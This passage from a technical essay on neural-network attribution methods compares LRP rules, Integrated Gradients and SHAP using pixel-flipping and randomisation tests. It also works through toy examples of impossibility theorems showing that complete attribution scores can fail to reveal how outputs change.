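| Sinkhorn with negative contributions | 40% | 0.427 | 0.820 | 1.00 |
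| Random map | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

LRP-0 is barely better than a random map on ABPC, while the z+ rule scores about eight times as high as LRP-0. LRP-0 also leaves most of the output to the biases, with its pixel scores accounting for only 8% on average, but the rest of the table doesn't support this as the reason for its low ABPC. The plain Sinkhorn rule leaves the least to the biases and has the second-lowest ABPC, while its signed version leaves them 40% and comes close to the best.

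The size of the squares probably hurts LRP-0 too. Its positive and negative scores largely cancel within squares of this size, so the order of the squares depends on the small amounts left over.

The rules also differ in stability. Tiny noise that barely changed the network's output moved the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the z+ and αβ maps far less. All of these maps still added up to the output. For a typical photograph among the 40 that Gibaru and Nyiri used, the noise switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs on or off and changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling windows.

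The ranking was different on ConvNeXt-Tiny, the newer network whose hidden values can be negative, so a rule's success on one network is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. The αβ rule with activity-dependent weights had the highest ABPC, 0.249, compared with 0.216 for a corrected version of the z+ rule. When Gibaru and Nyiri kept only the top 10% of pixels and blurred the rest, the network still recognised 47% of the photographs with the αβ rule and 41% with the corrected z+ rule. The corrected αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 produced scores whose absolute values summed to 21 times the output.

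### Conserved totals that forget the class

The last column of the VGG-16 table is troubling because, for every rule except LRP-0, the heatmaps for the network's first-choice and second-choice classes rank the pixels the same way. For rules that use only positive contributions, the convergence result of Sixt and colleagues mentioned earlier explains this.

Under the z+ rule, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in fractions that are never negative. We can write a layer's fractions as a matrix with one column per neuron, where each column sums to 1 because relevance is conserved. To pass relevance down through several layers, we multiply their matrices.

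Suppose that every layer has two neurons, the first sending 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and the second sending 40% of its relevance there. The rest goes to the other neuron below. Let one class start with all its relevance on the first neuron and another class with all of it on the second. The table shows how much of each class's relevance is on the first neuron after a number of layers:

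| Layers | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

Each layer averages the two patterns a little more, shrinking the difference between them by a factor of 0.3 without losing any relevance. Once the patterns have merged, each pixel's score is the output times a fixed number, so the choice of class changes only the total.

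The proof by Sixt and colleagues requires the matrices themselves to approach a limit as the number of layers grows, and that limit can't have a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Relevance mixes more slowly across the image in convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch.

Negative fractions can prevent the convergence. If one neuron sends 2 and −1 times its relevance to the two neurons below, and the other sends −1 and 2 times, each neuron's fractions still sum to 1, but the difference between the classes triples in each layer. This keeps the classes apart but also amplifies noise. Sixt and colleagues found that the αβ rule stopped converging only for large values of α and β, and its maps then became rather noisy.

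The convergence test used 200 photographs. It started with two random sets of relevance instead of a real class, passed both down the network, and compared the resulting patterns by cosine similarity, where 1 means that they are the same apart from scale. Every tested method that modifies the gradient's backward pass reached at least 0.99, except for LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, although the αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even on a network with only six layers, the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999. DeepLIFT also converged when it was prevented from mixing positive and negative relevance.

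In a photograph containing both a cat and a dog, the z+ heatmaps on VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem earlier because most photographs in the standard datasets show only one kind of object. They add that the problem may not matter in some applications. For example, local details may be enough to explain a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, because the disease affects the whole brain and there is little conflicting evidence.

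This is also a reason for caution about the z+ rule's good pixel-flipping results. Blurring a dog lowers the output for its breed, and presumably for similar breeds too. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that maps covering the object score well on their test, so a map can do well without showing why the network preferred one breed to another.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a more direct check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replace a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer back, and compare the heatmaps from before and after. They argue that the weights encode what the network has learned, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on them is useless for debugging. The gradient of a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, by contrast, is (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do.

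Sixt and colleagues ran the cumulative version on VGG-16 and compared maps with SSIM, a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. For the converging methods, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they randomised some of the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole z+ map but left its pattern intact. Conservation would have this effect on a converged map, because the scores must add up to the output and so change sign with it.

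Binder and colleagues, most of whom had also helped develop LRP, object to using this test to rank methods. Their main point about the measurement is that noise does best. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches A and B from the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero and they seem to pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps explain why the gradient and Gradient×Input do well here and badly at pixel flipping.

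They also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make the output depend on it, so the grass should get a low score both before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. For example, two equally large groups of neurons might feed into a neuron above through random weights, with one group five times as active as the other. If the more active group contributes a positive amount, the chance that the other group contributes at least as much is only about 6%. In networks with residual connections, the shortcut also lets signals bypass the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should not have changed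 much either.

These are good reasons not to treat a bigger change as a better result. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a check of whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all, and they concede that pixel flipping has its own problem with implausible images. But their objections don't explain the convergence result, because the cat and dog heatmaps come from the same trained network, with no randomised layers and no noise. The lower layers can explain why the background is missing from both maps, but not why both maps highlight the same parts of the two animals.

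Other work shows that the test's outcome depends on its setup. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), used images with several objects and trained different networks to name different objects. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation then passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also vary with how one draws the random weights.

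*Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes that relevance takes through the network as well as the final maps. Randomising the weights drastically changed the routes of the αβ rule. Yet on ViT-B/16, the rule's heatmaps before and after full randomisation had a rank correlation of 0.454, the highest of all the methods tested. The rule uses the weights, but much of that information is lost by the time the relevance reaches the pixels.

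### Varying conservation alone

A test of whether conservation itself helps would have to change only the total of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number does this, but it can't affect a ranking of pixels, a share of relevance or a normalised map. Any other way of correcting the total also changes the scores relative to each other, so a better result could come from that change instead.

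Some recent experiments come close to testing whether adding up matters. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru compared their rule, which conserves the total only up to a factor, with four standard LRP rules. They kept the highest-scoring pixels of handwritten digits and blackened the rest. With every method, the network quickly got back to more than 95% accuracy. A common factor can't change which pixels score highest, so any differences between the methods come from how the rules split relevance.

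Zhang and colleagues tuned α separately for each layer of VGG-16 and set β to α − 1, which preserves the αβ rule's conservation condition. Their faithfulness measure, based on how the output changes when they mask pixels, was 1.46 for the tuned rule, 0.36 for Grad-CAM and 0.09 for LRP-0. They define the measure as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, so these scores can at best be used to rank the methods. In that ranking, Grad-CAM, which doesn't conserve the total, falls between two methods that are meant to conserve it.

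The evidence from transformers is mixed. As we saw, neither way of handling attention was consistently better at locating objects. AttnLRP had the best pixel-flipping result in the ViT-B/16 table, although its softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance.

The best evidence for conservation comes from ConvNeXt-Tiny. Gradient×Input can't conserve the total there because of layer normalisation, and its ABPC was 0.063. Gibaru and Nyiri computed LRP-0 with the normalisation factors held constant, which does conserve the total, and its ABPC was 0.216. But the two maps had a rank correlation of only 0.12, so holding the factors constant also changed the order of the pixels almost completely.

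A narrower comparison is between two versions of the z+ rule on the same network. The usual version lost 45% of the output in the median photograph, at residual sums where both contributions were negative. The corrected version differs only at neurons with no positive contributions, where it divides the relevance among the negative ones. Running both through the same pixel-flipping test would come closer to isolating the effect of conservation, although the correction also gives some pixels more relevance.

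## Can scores that add up show how the output would change?

Pixel flipping relies on the assumption that altering the pixels with the highest relevance scores will reduce the output most. But conservation only means that the pixels' scores add up to the present output. It doesn't determine how the output would change if a pixel became brighter, darker or black, so a pixel's score can be very different from the effect of changing that pixel.

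*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* uses the product x₁x₂x₃ as an example. For the input (2, 3, 4), the output is 24, and setting any one number to zero lowers the output by 24. These three effects add up to 72, so scores that sum to 24 can't match all of them. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values treat the inputs alike, giving each a score of 8. LRP's rule for products, which splits relevance equally between two factors, gives (6, 6, 12) if the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, and (12, 6, 6) if it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first.

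The paper also compared scores with the effect of masking single words in a BERT model trained to judge film reviews. On short texts, the average correlation was 0.52 for LRP with fixed attention weights, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On long reviews, the figures were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, but its scores had almost no correlation on average with the effect of masking a word. Single-word effects are an imperfect standard, though, because when the experimenters removed many words in order of importance, both versions of LRP separated important words from unimportant ones better than the single-word effects did.

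In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard toy model of chaotic weather. They used the equations to calculate the true derivatives, and then multiplied these by the inputs. The network's own derivatives had almost no correlation with its Gradient×Input and LRP scores, between −0.08 and 0.02. The two quantities calculated from the equations also disagreed, so the mismatch comes from measuring two different things rather than from a badly trained network.

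### Scores that sum and scores that stay the same

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within one linear piece, the output always responds to the pixels in the same way, so a heatmap of that response should be the same for every image in the piece. Srinivas and Fleuret call this property weak dependence. The map may depend only on the slopes and the constant of the linear piece.

In the small network, the images (1, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 2) lie in the same linear piece but have outputs of 4 and 8. If the scores have to sum exactly to the output, one fixed set of scores can't work for both images.

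Srinivas and Fleuret prove something stronger, because their definition of completeness is broader than a sum. They only require that some function φ can recover the output from the map S(x) and the image:

φ(S(x), x) = f(x) for every network f and image x.

In the small network, even the gradient map meets this requirement. Multiplying the derivatives 5, 1 and −3 by the pixel values and adding the results gives the network's output, which is 4 for one image and 8 for the other. This works only because the network has no constants. If we give h₁ a bias of 1, the output for (1, 2, 1) rises from 4 to 6 but the derivatives stay the same, so the output can't be worked out from the image and the derivatives alone.

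The general proof counts numbers. A linear piece with d pixels has d slopes and one constant, which makes d + 1 numbers, while a heatmap has only d. Two different linear pieces must therefore share a heatmap. The function φ would then have to return the outputs of both pieces from the same map and image, for every image in the region. That is impossible, because two different linear functions can't agree throughout a region. (Strictly speaking, the counting step needs maps that vary continuously with the slopes and the constant. Otherwise one could hide two numbers in one score by interleaving their digits.)

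The conflict also arises if the scores only have to add up to f(x) − f(baseline). One exception is when the image and the baseline lie in the same linear piece of f, because the piece's constant term then cancels in the subtraction.

To show what this means for Integrated Gradients, Srinivas and Fleuret use a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both pixels are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The function jumps when only one pixel crosses 1, which a ReLU network can't do, but the same thing happens with the continuous function x₁ + 2x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1). With a black baseline, the scores are:

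| Image | Srinivas and Fleuret's function | Continuous function |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5, 3.5 | 2.5, 3 |
| (2, 2) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10, 6 | 10, 8 |
| Slopes at all three images | 3, 1 | 3, 2 |

At both images the output is more sensitive to pixel 1, but pixel 2 has the higher score at the first image and the two pixels tie at the second. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. A defender of Integrated Gradients could reply that the scores correctly describe how the output rises from a black image, and mislead only someone who reads them as sensitivities. Pixel 2 did contribute more on the way to (1.5, 1.5), because the output was more sensitive to it along most of the path.

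### Why complete scores can be no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for many kinds of network, readers cannot work out anything about the slopes from the scores. The paper, first released in 2022, covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

Suppose that someone wants to know whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the output. They look at the scores and answer yes or no by whatever rule they like. We can judge the rule by two numbers:

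- Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it answers yes when yes is correct. (This is the statistical term and has nothing to do with sensitivity maps.)
- Its *specificity* is the probability that it answers no when no is correct.

Both are worst cases over all the networks for which the answer in question is correct. Somebody who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem says that no rule based on the scores can do better than this kind of guessing:

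specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem needs two more assumptions. First, the class of possible networks must be rich enough that a network's behaviour near the image doesn't determine its behaviour further away. Ordinary ReLU networks easily satisfy this. Second, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of the image that the question is about.

Three networks with a single pixel are enough to show the idea of the proof. Take a black baseline and a pixel with a brightness of 2:

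| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness forces the score to be 1 in every row, so any rule must treat the three networks alike. If a rule answers yes with probability q when the score is 1, the top row limits its sensitivity to at most q, and the bottom row limits its specificity to at most 1 − q. Adding these two bounds gives the theorem's inequality.

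With more pixels, linearity lets us change one score without affecting the others. We can add an extra neuron to the small network:

f_new = f − 8·ReLU(1 − 2x₃)

The new neuron is inactive whenever pixel 3 has a brightness of at least 0.5, so the output doesn't change near the image (1, 2, 1). But the output for a black image falls from 0 to −8. The Integrated Gradients score of pixel 3 rises from −3 to 5, while pixels 1 and 2 keep their scores of 5 and 2. The scores now correctly sum to 12, the difference between the output of 4 for the image and −8 for the black image. Pixel 3 now has a large positive score, although making it brighter still lowers the output as much as before.

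We could give any pixel any score by choosing other numbers, without changing the network's behaviour near the image. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this kind of argument to two practical tasks besides describing local behaviour. One is finding spurious features, such as a copyright tag that a classifier should not be using. The other is recourse, where someone refused a loan wants to know which change would get it approved.

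They also analyse how often a score has the wrong sign, not just the worst case. In one dimension, with a baseline distribution centred on zero, they find that the sign is wrong with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. For example, if f(x) = x and the average baseline is zero, an input of −1 gets a score of −1, although raising the input raises the output. If the inputs are spread evenly around zero, the sign is wrong half the time. Dividing the score by the signed difference between the input and the baseline would correct the error here, but it doesn't help with the three networks in the table.

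### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem shows that for any rule, there are networks on which the rule does no better than guessing, not that scores are uninformative for every network. Someone who knew more about the network could exclude some of the cases where the rule fails. For example, if we knew that a one-pixel network was linear, a score of 1 at a brightness of 2 would imply a slope of 1/2.

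Training might also make networks like the altered one above unlikely, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. The complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing. The gradient also performed close to chance on the image datasets, although the theorem does not cover it. The gradient is exactly right for changes small enough to stay inside one linear piece, but Gibaru and Nyiri's noise test on VGG-16 showed that these pieces are tiny in large image networks. A visible change probably crosses many pieces, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the slopes in the others.

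This weakens the case for replacing decompositions with gradient maps. A gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes in the input, but people often want to know about much larger ones.

Changing the baseline may partly solve this problem. If we move it from 0 to 1.9 in the one-pixel table, the scores become 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which have the same signs as the slopes. But the scores now divide up a tiny difference in output between two similar images, so they no longer explain why the output is 1.

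### Does the theorem cover LRP?

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers methods that calculate scores from the function f, the image and a baseline. LRP doesn't fit this description well. It has no baseline that the user can choose, although Higgs and colleagues describe it as having an implicit one, which is zero for LRP-0. Its scores also depend on how the network computes f. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute this to LRP and DeepLIFT using finite differences in place of gradients. The chain rule makes gradients independent of a network's intermediate steps, but it generally fails for finite differences.

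The theorem doesn't apply to LRP-0, for a reason that depends on whether the network has biases. Without biases, the scores are complete with a black baseline, but the class of networks is no longer rich enough. Doubling the image must double the output, so a network's behavior near the image can't be unrelated to its behavior on the path from black. With biases, the class is rich enough, but the pixel scores are no longer complete because part of the relevance is assigned to the biases.

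We can see the effect of this in the three one-pixel networks, where LRP-0 gives:

| Network | Pixel | Biases | Sum | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The pixel's scores have the right signs because the biases absorb the rest of the output. If the pixel's score alone had to equal the output, it would be 1 in every row and would carry no information about the slope. Giving the biases a share means the pixel's score no longer equals the output, but it allows the scores to show something about how the output would change.

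LRP-0's scores are still right about small changes when the small network includes the extra neuron. The neuron is inactive for (1, 2, 1) and receives no relevance, so the scores stay at 5, 2 and −3. But blacking out pixel 3 activates the neuron and lowers the output from 4 to −1. LRP-0's score of −3 suggests a rise of 3, while the Integrated Gradients score of 5 happens to match this fall exactly. Which method is right depends on the size of the change.

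The z+ rule isn't linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it can still credit pixels that don't affect the output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested it on a version of VGG19 in which some regions of the image were disconnected from the class score and could not affect it. The experimenters inserted a layer with two extra neurons that collected the activity of the disconnected regions with opposite signs. Their contributions cancelled in the next layer, so the network still computed the same function. But the z+ rule counts only positive contributions and leaves out the negative ones that cancelled them, so most of the relevance moved to the disconnected regions.

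### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on altered inputs to find out. They conclude that this can outperform many more complicated attribution methods. For pixel 3 of the small network, with pixels 1 and 2 held at 1 and 2, a few runs give:

| Brightness of pixel 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
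| Output of the original network | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Output with the extra neuron | −1 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

In the table, brightening pixel 3 lowers the output of both networks, but blacking it out has opposite effects in the two. A single score for the pixel could not show all of this.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare the effect is. If a fraction q of the changes of interest would noticeably alter the output, n runs with randomly chosen changes miss all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 5%, 59 runs reduce this probability to just under 5%. A classifier that reacts only to one specific pattern of pixels would need far more runs, and a heatmap might then help decide where to look. The altered images can also be unlike any real photograph, as in pixel flipping.

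Even a perfect account of how the output changes can't show that a pixel carries information about the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the correct answer but help the model remove noise. Suppose pixel 1 contains a signal of 2 plus noise of 1, and pixel 2 contains only the same noise. The classifier x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal, and LRP-0, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a black baseline all give scores of 3 and −1. Pixel 2 affects the output but carries no information about the class by itself. It would be wrong to take its score as evidence that it is related to the class, and pixel flipping would lead to the same mistake.

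For some narrower questions, a change in method can make the inference from the scores valid. People often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is unsafe, because a feature can have SHAP values of zero for all realistic inputs and still affect the output on those inputs. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic mixtures of inputs, and the model's behaviour there can cancel the feature's effect in the scores. If the average includes those mixtures, a small value does mean that the feature is safe to drop.

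The methods in Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem satisfy both axioms, but this doesn't make their scores informative about how the output would change. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. That description fits Srinivas and Fleuret's result better. Sarpong and Commey mainly recommend reporting the assumptions behind every attribution, including the baseline. This would prevent some misunderstandings, but the theorem holds even if the reader knows the method and the baseline.

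### Starting again from simpler functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite the theorem as one reason to doubt the usual axioms. Their 2025 proposal keeps only linearity and builds attributions from the simplest functions they could find, indicator functions, which equal 1 if the input lies in a given box and 0 otherwise. With two pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the box might require x₁ to lie between a and b, and x₂ between c and d. They suggest giving pixel 1 a score of d − c if it meets its condition and 0 if it doesn't. When d − c is large, the condition on pixel 2 is easy to meet, so pixel 1 should get most of the credit for the input being in the box.

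Any continuous function is approximately a weighted sum of such boxes, so linearity then determines its scores. As the boxes get smaller, the score of pixel 1 approaches

R₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy,

which is the average output when pixel 1 keeps its value and pixel 2 takes every possible value. Statisticians already use this quantity in partial dependence plots, which show how the average changes as x₁ varies.

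For f = 3x₁ − x₂ and the image (1, 1), the scores are 2.5 and 0.5. They sum to 3 instead of the output of 2, and pixel 2 gets a positive score although it lowers the output. But if we calculate pixel 1's score at every brightness from 0 to 1, it rises from −0.5 to 2.5. This rise of 3 equals pixel 1's effect on the output, so the whole curve contains information that a single score doesn't.

Because this method drops completeness, the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it, but its scores can still fail to show how the output would change. With only one pixel, there is nothing to average over, so the score equals the output. The three one-pixel networks, rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, would all still get a score of 1.

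Taimeskhanov and Garreau's framework allows other choices, however. They show that any linear attribution that varies continuously with the function is a weighted average of the function's outputs, possibly with negative weights. Choosing an attribution method therefore means choosing which inputs to run the network on and how to weight the results. A weight of 1 on a slightly brighter version of the image and −1 on the image itself gives

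f(brighter image) − f(image),

which is the answer to the question about brightening the pixel. It takes two runs of the network, and the resulting scores have no reason to add up to the output.
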